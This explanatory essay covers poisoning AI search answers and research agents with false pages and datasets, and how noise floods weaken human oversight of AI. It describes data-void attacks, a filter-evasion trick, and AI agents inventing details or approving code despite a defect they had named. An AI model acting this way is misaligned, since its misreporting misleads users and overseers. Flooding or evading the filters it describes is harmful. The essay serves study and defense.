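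## False pages that reach AI answers through web search

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false page's claims on the day the page appears. The page affects a trained model only if it gets through the filters and a developer then trains on it, which can take months. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist is one example of a feature that answers from web pages. According to the company's help pages, it looks for relevant pages, has an AI model write a brief answer from them, and links to one or two as sources.

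Retrieving a false page does not change the model. The model processes the page along with the question and must retrieve it again the next time someone asks. Deleting the page therefore usually ends the effect once the search engine updates its index, whereas a false claim learned in training stays until the developer corrects the model. But other sites may have copied the page before it was deleted, and a crawler may have stored it for training.

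### Why rare topics are exposed

The chance that a web search turns up a false page depends on how many other pages match the question, not on how many pages exist. If someone publishes three false pages on a subject, and an AI system bases its answer on two matching pages picked at random, the chance that it uses a false one is higher when few other pages match.

| True pages on the subject | Chance that at least one of the two is false | Chance that both are false |
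|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2% | 0.007% |
| 30 | 18% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

When both pages are false, they can also seem to confirm each other. Real search engines rank pages instead of picking them at random, which should protect well-covered subjects more than the table suggests, but ranking can't help if no true page about a subject exists.

Researchers call such a gap a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Many private individuals' names are probably data voids, as is almost any newly invented story, because nobody publishes a denial before the story appears.

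### The hot-dog ranking

In February 2026 the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above Google's search results were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not.

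*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Germain's account. Despite the title, the speed suggests retrieval rather than training, since developers don't retrain and release a model within a day of a page going online. Less than four hours after Schneier's post appeared, a reader of his blog asked xAI's chatbot Grok about the ranking, and the answer already mentioned the blog.

Some chatbots noted that Germain's page might be a joke. After he added a sentence saying it was not satire, they seemed to treat it as more serious for a while. They apparently gave some weight to this assurance, which is worthless as evidence.

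Germain's page had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data on searches for the topic is a flat line. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with a page about a later contest, but failed. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that his page had more support by then because several blog posts and his BBC article had repeated the ranking, though the BBC article said it was false. Coverage of a hoax can therefore help it in a search, but it can also correct the AI's answer, as when Grok called Germain's page "deliberately fake".

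Germain found companies influencing AI answers in the same way on medical products and personal finance. He also cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, about 44% of the time, cited a list where a company had ranked itself first. He expects AI answers to be reliable on topics such as Plato's main ideas, where many sources agree, and much less reliable on product recommendations, local businesses and breaking news.

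### The rabies hoax

Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai post absurd falsehoods, hoping AI systems will repeat them. One of their favorite stories was that US vice president JD Vance had died of rabies. In a longer version, Vance had first bitten Donald Trump, who hoped the infection would give him superpowers.

On 25 June 2026, news sites reported that DuckDuckGo's Search Assist was giving users the false answer that both men had died of rabies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI and had taken the story from the Reddit group.

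The question of whether Trump had died of rabies was a data void, even though he is one of the most written-about people in the world. Thousands of pages that week must have shown him alive, but few would have mentioned rabies, and a search that matches words would tend to favor the pages that did. To reject the story, the system would have had to connect it with news about Trump on other subjects, or detect that no major news outlet had reported a president's death.

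In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) blames the error partly on the Reddit campaign and partly on the AI combining its sources badly. DuckDuckGo's AI features use other companies' models, many of them small, such as GPT-5.4 nano and Claude 4.5 Haiku. A stronger model might have detected that the ABC report did not support the claim.

DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. The company fixed the result and planned further updates. The publicity doesn't seem to have discouraged the group, which had about 45,000 members in June. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026) put its following at 46,000 in August.

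### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is much larger, with about 150 website domains aimed at 49 countries. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own. Few people read it directly. One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder.

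NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, concluded that the network's intended audience was AI. Its March 2025 report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that January that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The report also describes an audit in which NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33% of answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no clear verdict in 18%.

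Six weeks after the audit, four academics ran their own test and got a very different figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

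The citations depended heavily on the kind of question. The table's totals follow from 32 answers per question.

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims modeled on Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful manipulation would have produced citations across all kinds of questions. The citations appeared only for narrow claims that reliable sources had hardly covered, so the researchers attribute them to data voids. They also criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions, for not publishing all of them or its scoring rules, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard had a separate category for debunked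 answers, so this last objection must concern how it sorted particular answers. Outsiders can't check that sorting without the scoring rules.

The two percentages don't contradict each other, because they come from different questions and chatbots. The academics' broad questions are probably closer to what a user would ask about the war in Ukraine in general. NewsGuard's are closer to what someone would ask to check a strange rumor they had just seen, and these users may most need a correct answer.

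Data voids explain the Pravda citations better than they explain the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. In 17 of the 21 cases, the chatbot endorsed the false claim without citing a Pravda page for it. It may have used pages that it did not cite, learned the claim in training, or made it up. Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots are unlikely to have made the claims up, because several gave the same false answers. But they did not test the other explanations, and they call their study preliminary.

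Alyukov and colleagues also treat flooding and data voids as rival explanations, although the two can work together. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network copies everything, whether or not Western media have covered it, so it does not seem to be looking for gaps. This is evidence about the network's intentions, but a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many gaps without looking for them, and chatbots can cite its pages only after they are published.

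Data voids can also close. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published an informal retest of two of NewsGuard's questions, including one about whether Ukraine's president had banned Trump's social network (UTS, 2025). ChatGPT and Copilot both answered that the claims were false and linked to fact-checks. The fact-checks may explain the correct answers, though the companies could also have improved their chatbots in the meantime.

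### False data for AI researchers

Scientists increasingly have AI agents find data online and analyze it, so a false dataset can end up in a research report. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested this on five topics: hiring discrimination, immigration and fertility in Europe, traffic stops in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and how generative AI affects motivation. For each topic, they took a real public dataset and made two false versions, one that contradicted the real finding and one that exaggerated it. They kept the files in private storage so that nobody outside the experiment could download them, though the storage looked public to the agents.

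The agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, Codex running GPT-5.5, and Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro. One researcher falsified the data, and another separately wrote the research questions, which never mentioned a dataset. Each agent received three versions of every question, ranging from a single neutral sentence to a long request for critical analysis. With five repetitions, there were 450 runs, each using one false dataset.

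The agents downloaded the false data in 84% of runs. In just under 50%, they reported its results with no caveat, and in another 10% they reported them with reservations. They flagged a problem in only 6% of runs (27), and in 23 of those they attributed it to honest error. Gemini accepted the data without caveat most often (62%), followed by Claude (55%) and Codex (31%). Data that contradicted the real finding was about as effective as data that exaggerated it.

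Asking agents for critical analysis reduced the share of reports with a false conclusion from 61% to 27%. These agents were less likely to download the false data, and more likely to drop it because it didn't suit the methods the question required, but they were not reliably better at spotting that it was false.

The genuine datasets were also available, but finding them did not protect agents that couldn't tell which version to trust. Agents that retrieved both versions sometimes criticized the real one, repeating objections from the false dataset's description. One agent stated that the false study had been preregistered, meaning that its plan was recorded before the data were collected, although the description did not mention this.

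The real hiring data ended in 2021 and the real traffic data in 2018, while the false versions appeared to continue into later years. Someone asking about recent trends would naturally prefer the false versions.

The researchers then tried two sets of added instructions. One told the agent to behave as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The other added an audit of each dataset with five checks: whether credible papers use it, how popular it is, whether its numbers look odd, whether it agrees with related datasets, and whether someone might have manipulated it.

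| Instructions | Used the false data | Reported its results, with or without caveats | Flagged the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question only | 86% | 77% | 8% |
| Scientist role | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Scientist role and audit | 40% | 9% | 77% |

Agents still accepted the false results without caveat in 17% of runs with the scientist role alone, but in none with the audit. The audit also led to wrong advice against genuine datasets in three cases.

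The explicit warning about manipulation was one of five checks, and the researchers never tested it alone, so nobody knows how much a simple warning would help. Based on the agents' logs, the researchers suspect the warning helped by making the agents consider manipulation at all. Disagreement with related datasets was the strongest predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by unusual numbers. Comparing datasets is only possible when related ones exist, so the most effective check is weakest on rare topics, where it is most needed.

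The 84% download rate may not carry over to the open web, because the agents had instructions to start with a search tool that covered the four sites that hosted the false data. Gyevnár and colleagues argue that this made little difference, since the tool returned many other datasets and the agents chose among them. All five topics are also socially contested, and agents might be harder to mislead where scientists agree. The researchers say nobody has yet observed the attack outside the laboratory.

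### Flooding or missing sources

None of these cases shows a flood burying true pages that answered the same question. Germain needed one page, and each run of the science experiment used one dataset. The Reddit group posted its story many times, but the AI answer cited a single article. Repetition may have helped the story reach that article. Lawfare describes this process for Russian disinformation, which can saturate fringe outlets before AI systems pick it up.

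The number of false pages seems to matter mainly because more pages cover more subjects. Three million articles, each on a different subject that few other pages cover, could affect many more answers than three million about one well-known event. To test this, researchers would have to vary the numbers of false and true pages separately on a closed copy of the web and see which changes the answers more. Researchers studying the Pravda network could not do this because they tested chatbots on the live web.

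Search companies could counter high volume by removing duplicates and blocking the sites responsible. That would help against the Pravda network, which republishes the same material across many domains, but it would not have stopped Germain. For data voids, Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn the chatbots that use them when results are poor, and work with news organizations to fill gaps in advance. Some search engines already show such warnings to people, though inconsistently. News organizations can prepare for predictable subjects, but they can't correct invented stories in advance.

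DuckDuckGo corrected one false answer, and its planned updates may do more. Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. During Germain's Scientific American interview, the host searched Google for the best traffic police at hula-hooping, a topic for which Germain had published another made-up ranking. The AI Overview named two officers who do not exist.

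## How noise weakens human oversight of AI outputs

Anyone can find out that the two hula-hooping officers don't exist by looking them up, but oversight depends on someone doing so. The argument that noise weakens oversight has four premises. First, checking takes human time, which is scarce. Second, people miss faults more often when faults are rare. Third, checkers need sources that are independent of the output they are checking, and noise contaminates those sources. Fourth, people can more easily dismiss true evidence of a fault where fakes are common. The first premise has good evidence from people who check AI output for a living, while support for the other three comes largely from other kinds of work.

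### Limited reading time

Suppose a team receives 200 reports a day about faults in an AI system, 20 of them real, and has time to read 100. If it picks at random, it reads ten real ones on average. Someone then adds 1,800 false reports. The team still reads 100, but now only 1% of the reports are real, so it reads an average of one real report.

An automatic screen can undo much of this damage. The table assumes a screen that keeps 95% of real reports and 10% of false ones.

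| False reports added | Screen | Reports left to read | Real ones among them | Real ones the team reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,800 | No | 2,000 | 20 | 1 |
| 1,800 | Yes | 217 | 19 | about 9 |
| None | Yes | 37 | 19 | 19 |
| 18,000 | Yes | 1,837 | 19 | about 1 |

With the screen, the team reads almost as many real reports as before the flood. But the flood still does harm, because without the flood the same screen would have let the team read all 19 real reports. A flooder can also reduce the number of real reports the team reads to one again by sending ten times as many false reports, which costs little if a language model writes them.

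In the example, every report takes the same time to read. In practice, a false report that a reader can reject in seconds adds little work, but a convincing one may take longer than a real one because the reader has to keep looking for a fault that isn't there.

The best-known flood of false submissions came in 2017 and did not need a language model. The US Federal Communications Commission had asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, using real people's names without their consent. A college student submitted 7.7 million opposing it under invented names.

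Two years later, a Harvard student named Max Weiss used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program. They made up more than half of the comments the federal website received on the proposal. People he asked to tell the generated comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told the officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

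These cases are only analogies for oversight of AI, because the officials were reading the public's views, not checking a machine's work. They are also a weak test of the premise. An agency is supposed to answer arguments rather than count how many people made them, so it can read one copy of a form letter and set the rest aside. Weiss's comments would have been harder to set aside because no two used the same words.

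### The curl project

A closer case is curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. Its founder, Stenberg (2025), explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that seven experienced maintainers assess every report of a possible security flaw. In September 2025, three or four reports were arriving each week. Each could take from hours to several days and usually involved more than one maintainer.

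The curl project paid a bounty for real flaws, and more and more people sent in reports that a chatbot had written. *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk by Stenberg (2026), examines one that attributed a flaw to a function that does not exist and included a record of a crash that never happened. In 2025, fewer than one report in twenty described a real vulnerability.

According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg first asked people submitting reports to curl to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Curl stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026. The people who sent these reports wanted money and were not trying to bury other reports, so curl's noise problem arose without deliberate flooding.

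The invented reports then nearly disappeared. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities that April at 15% to 16%, at least as high as before the AI reports began, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from better AI tools rather than from the end of the bounty.

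But the maintainers were no better off, because reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025. In one week in October 2026 they received about ten a day, as Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Accurate reports also take longer to assess than nonsense. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) describes the main maintainers as overloaded and announces that people should file all but the most serious reports in public, so that outsiders can help check them. However, this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Curl also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time.

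A large number of mostly true reports overwhelmed the team too. This supports the premise that time is scarce, but it also means filtering out false reports can't fully solve the problem.

Curl also provides a direct count of how often people agree with an AI system's findings. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and judged three not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backward, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The project had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains the low confirmation rate. Nearly two weeks after the reports arrived, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

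### Why people miss rare faults

The 1,800 false reports in the example also make real reports rarer among those the team reads, from one in ten to one in a hundred. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

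Professionals show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that only about 1% of all cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital's radiologists had missed. The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, so rarity was not the only difference, but one would expect people to try harder with real patients.

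Rarity could have this effect even on someone whose eyesight and attention have not declined. Suppose a suspicious mark is 20 times as likely to appear on an image with a target as on one without. If half the images contain a target, an image with the mark has a 95% chance of containing one. If only 1% do, the chance is 17%. A person who reports a target whenever one seems more likely than not will report the marked image in the first case but not in the second.

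Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The increase in the evidence they demanded was larger when they learned after each trial whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Small studies tended to report the largest increases, so the published average may be too high.

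If the team in the example missed 30% of the real reports it read, it would recognize an average of 0.7 a day instead of one. That loss is small compared with the drop from ten to one, which comes entirely from limited time.

Noise can also make faults more common. If false web pages cause an AI system to give more wrong answers, its users will see errors more often, and the experiments suggest that this would make them more likely to report the next one. The premise therefore applies best to people sorting through reports, or to a reliable system with few faults among many outputs. The experiments use pictures, so applying the premise to AI oversight is still an analogy. To test it there, researchers would have to give people the same faulty AI outputs mixed with different numbers of sound ones.

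There is also an economic reason to check less when faults are rare. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who reads an AI draft for *V* minutes and finds a fault, if there is one, with probability 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*). Here *κ* is the average time needed to find a fault. Let *q* be the share of drafts with a fault, *R* the minutes needed to fix one now, and *c* the minutes it will cost somebody later if it gets through. The reader loses the least time overall with

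*V* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*₀), where *q*₀ = *κ*/(*c* − *R*),

and should not check at all if *q* is below *q*₀. In Lijo's example *κ* is 5, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, so *q*₀ is about 0.85%. The reader should then spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% are faulty, but less than one minute if 1% are.

This works only if the reader knows the true error rate. Lijo had one AI model check briefs that another had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told the checker that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment did not involve people, who may respond less mechanically to a stated error rate.

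Lijo's model puts no limit on the working day. If the day is limited to eight hours and the error rate is 10%, the reader can spend the full 12 minutes on each of 39 drafts and will find about 92% of the faults. If 390 drafts arrive, the reader has just over one minute for each and will find about 22% of the faults, even if the drafts are no worse than before.

### People checking AI's work

Several studies have measured how well people check AI output without noise flooding. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

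Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners caught 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

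In two other tasks, the defect made the checks fail and a comment pointed it out. Seeing such a failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so its exact size means little, but the pattern is concerning for oversight of systems that are usually right.

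Better displays may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The effort needed to correct errors also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work.

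Doctors also missed most planted errors in a study cited by *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the errors.

These studies of AI oversight show that people miss many faults even when they have a single output to check and time to study it. None of the studies varied the number of outputs people had to check, so they don't measure how many more faults people would miss in a flood of outputs.

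### Contaminated sources and true reports that people dismiss

A reviewer who doubts an answer compares it with another source. Suppose one in five web pages on a subject repeats the same false claim. If an AI's answer makes that claim, a reviewer who checks it against one page will accept it 20% of the time. Requiring two pages to agree lowers this to 4%, but only if they got their information separately. If both copied the same original, the risk is still 20%.

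In the experiment with false datasets described earlier, which comes closest to testing this, AI agents accepted the false results without caveat in about half of the runs. People might have noticed more than the agents did, but Gyevnár and colleagues doubt it, because other researchers have found that scientific publications contain a growing number of references to works that don't exist. Authors, reviewers and editors all had a chance to check those references. Gyevnár and colleagues also expect citation and download counts to become a less reliable guide to a dataset's quality as AI-generated material spreads.

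The fourth premise extends the liar's dividend to faults in AI. A company could dismiss a true report that its product is dangerous as machine-made nonsense. The experiments on the liar's dividend concerned politicians' scandals, so they support this only by analogy. However, something similar happened at curl. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says many opponents of AI told him to ignore AI-written reports, but that doing so would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities. If curl had taken that advice in November, it would have discarded reports of five vulnerabilities and 36 other bugs in the batch from Anthropic alone.

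Evidence that anyone can reproduce is harder to dismiss. Many reports in that batch included a program that triggered the problem, so the maintainers did not have to trust the person or AI that wrote them. A screenshot of a chatbot's harmful answer is weaker evidence, because it is easy to fake and the chatbot may answer differently the next time.

### Screening by AI

AI systems already do much of the checking in science, sometimes without permission. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites Miryam Naddaf's 2025 news report in *Nature* about ICLR, a major AI conference that was flooded with machine-written peer reviews. Naddaf reported that the detection company Pangram had classified about 21% of the conference's roughly 76,000 reviews as entirely AI-written, compared with only about 1% of the submitted papers.

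AI reviewers can find many errors when they are used openly. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI system to search published AI papers for mistakes. In a sample of 60 papers, the system flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers agreed with 263 of them (83%). It also found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. If the screen in the capacity example kept only 60% of real reports, the team would read about six real ones a day instead of nine.

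Combining several AI review systems catches more errors than using one alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all of them together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter because a combined list of everything the systems flagged could flood the person reading it.

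All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found the same weakness in AI models that check medical notes, and none of five remedies fixed it. The physicians in the study it cites caught omissions about as often as other errors. Human reviewers might therefore help most by looking for what is missing, although the physicians still missed at least two-thirds of the omissions.

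Automated screening can also distract the people it is meant to help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert programmers received AI-written code reviews. The programmers found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

People who deliberately produce noise can also study the filters meant to remove it. Zhang and colleagues raised the share of one tarpit's meaningless pages that passed a training-data filter from 16.4% to 91.9% just by ending each paragraph with a period.

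### Do AI checkers share the errors of the models they check?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines AI judges that grade other models' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The problem was worst when the judge and the other model came from the same company.

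A second judge adds less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and measured how far their mistakes fell on the same questions. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes say nothing about another's, and 1 means that the judges always fail together. With *n* judges and an average correlation *ρ*, the panel carries about as much information as

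*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. A panel of ten judges built from small open models had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were worth only about 1.4.

Correlated mistakes would weaken a double screen. Suppose two screens each wrongly reject 5% of real reports, and the team sees every report that at least one of them keeps. If the screens' mistakes were independent, both would reject only 0.25% of real reports. With a correlation of 0.56, both would reject 2.9%, nearly twelve times as many. A flooder who learned what both screens fail to detect could also write false reports that pass them.

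It isn't clear how much using models from different companies helps. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between strong models from different companies (0.42) as between models from the same one (0.40). *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. That study measured the errors of small classifiers that read the models' internal activity, while Hossain and colleagues compared the models' stated choices, so both results may be right. Mixing strong and weak models gave Hossain and colleagues their most independent panel, equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But a majority vote of the three strong models was still more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%), because the models' individual accuracy mattered more than their independence.

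An AI checker can also find a defect and still approve the work. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a version of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model accepted 28 wrong code changes, even though it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. In those 16 cases, a person would have to read the review itself, not just the verdict, to see the defect.

### Provenance, identity and deposits

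Provenance records show where content came from and how it has changed. They address contaminated sources most directly, because a reviewer can see that two pages have the same origin and count them as one. Gyevnár and colleagues recommend that trusted third parties certify datasets. When told to audit where data came from, their agents stopped accepting false results without caveat.

Anyone can sign a false report, so a record of origin doesn't prove that a claim is true. Most honest material has no record of origin, and if people begin to distrust whatever lacks one, a genuine leaked document about a dangerous AI system will be easier to dismiss.

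Identity checks make a flood harder to produce. Curl's bans failed because new accounts were free, and its limit of two open code changes works only if people don't open more accounts. But the checks have to confirm that the named person sent the message. Checking only that each name belonged to a real person would have stopped the student's 7.7 million net neutrality comments but not the broadband companies' 8.5 million, which used real people's names. Identity checks also deter employees who want to report a fault at an AI company without losing their jobs.

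A deposit could deter people who send junk for money. Suppose a project pays $500 for a real flaw and keeps a deposit of *d* dollars if the report is worthless. Somebody whose reports are real 1% of the time loses money on average if *d* is more than 500 × 0.01/0.99, or about $5. With a deposit of about that size, a careful researcher who is right half the time would still gain almost $250 per report on average. But deposits exclude people who can't pay or who live where payment is difficult, and a project that keeps the money has a reason to reject good reports.

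They are also much weaker against somebody who floods on purpose. At $5 each, the 1,800 false reports in the capacity example would cost $9,000 a day. That would stop most pranksters, but a company trying to hide a dangerous fault might find it cheap.

### Outputs that a machine can check

The amount of AI output matters much less when checking it takes little effort. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Mathematicians normally rely on expert referees to find such errors, and a referee may need weeks for a single paper.

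The Xena Project reported in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer can check. Lean is a programming language in which every step of a proof must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program tests each step and rejects the proof if any fails. Fatigue and expectations from earlier proofs don't affect the result. Because the program applies rules and makes no guesses, it isn't prone to the same errors as the model that wrote the proof.

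That covers roughly 325 manuscripts and leaves about 400. If each of those took a week to check, one specialist would need nearly eight years to check them all. A flood of false proofs would barely slow checking in the first group, because the computer could reject them as fast as they arrived, but every false proof in the second group would take up a referee's time.

People still have to read the statement that each checked proof establishes, because a flawless proof can prove something slightly different from what the paper says if the code defines a term wrongly. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

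Few other outputs can be checked this completely. Tests can show that a program gives the right answers on chosen examples, but the code with silent defects in the coding study passed its tests. There are no formal rules for checking a summary of a patient's history or an answer about a distant war, so a person with time and a reliable source still has to check it.

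## When flooding is justified and who pays for it

Noise can take time from people who never agreed to sort through it, and it can spoil sources they rely on. Anyone who floods a channel therefore has to justify it to those people, as well as to the company or official they want to resist.

### The case in favor

The case for flooding rests on an imbalance of power and knowledge. Brunton and Nissenbaum, in *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, follow an ordinary city resident who is on camera as soon as she leaves her apartment. Companies also log her purchases, searches and movements. She doesn't know what they infer from these records or who buys them, but the results can affect whether she gets a job or a loan.

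A person whose data is being collected has few ways to resist other than flooding. She can't negotiate the terms of service, and a company that chose to collect less data would fall behind its competitors. Legislation is slow, and governments often want the same data for themselves. She also can't easily sue over a decision she never hears about. Decoys are cheap and nonviolent, and she can start using them without anyone's permission.

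Brunton and Nissenbaum defend flooding with two ideas from political philosophy. Philip Pettit defines freedom as security against arbitrary interference, so a company that could use a person's profile against her at will limits her freedom even if it never does so. John Rawls's maximin principle favors the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Brunton and Nissenbaum count people who are watched without knowing how or why among the worst off, and conclude that a just society should leave them flooding as a means of escape.

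Thomson, a scholar of visual communication, makes a similar argument for artists, describing data poisoning as a response to "an intrusion on the fundamental moral rights of artists and users".

### Objections and conditions

After a lecture on TrackMeNot, a woman in the audience said that praising deceit troubled her deeply. Kant held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer looking for his victim, and that view would rule out all decoys. Brunton and Nissenbaum reply that most people accept a lie that prevents serious harm. They require a legitimate aim, which the RAF had when it used chaff and the bank robber lacked when he used a crowd of look-alikes. They don't think a good aim is enough by itself.

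In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), a review of a book on obfuscation, Neil Chilson asks whether all obfuscation is lying, since people who swap loyalty cards send genuine but misleading signals. It also matters who receives the falsehood, because an invented query goes only to the search engine, while anyone may read and believe a false web page.

Critics also complained that TrackMeNot wastes bandwidth and the search company's computing power. Brunton and Nissenbaum answer that its traffic is tiny compared with video, and that nobody objects to the frivolous searches people type themselves. They argue that calling the decoy searches waste assumes the company's interests outweigh the user's privacy. Chilson replies that the owner of a resource normally decides which uses of it are wasteful. Brunton and Nissenbaum do require a very strong justification for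 noise that uses up all of a system's capacity, because that amounts to a denial-of-service attack.

Another objection is that people who send decoys are free riding on a service funded by other people's data. Brunton and Nissenbaum see nothing wrong with this if the tool is free to everyone and leaves nonusers no worse off. Chilson thinks they should have asked what would happen if everyone did it. If all users hid ads and sent false clicks, advertisers might stop funding free websites. Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that users never agreed to fair terms, since they hand over personal data without knowing how much they are giving up. That seems a better reason to renegotiate the terms than to give nothing in return.

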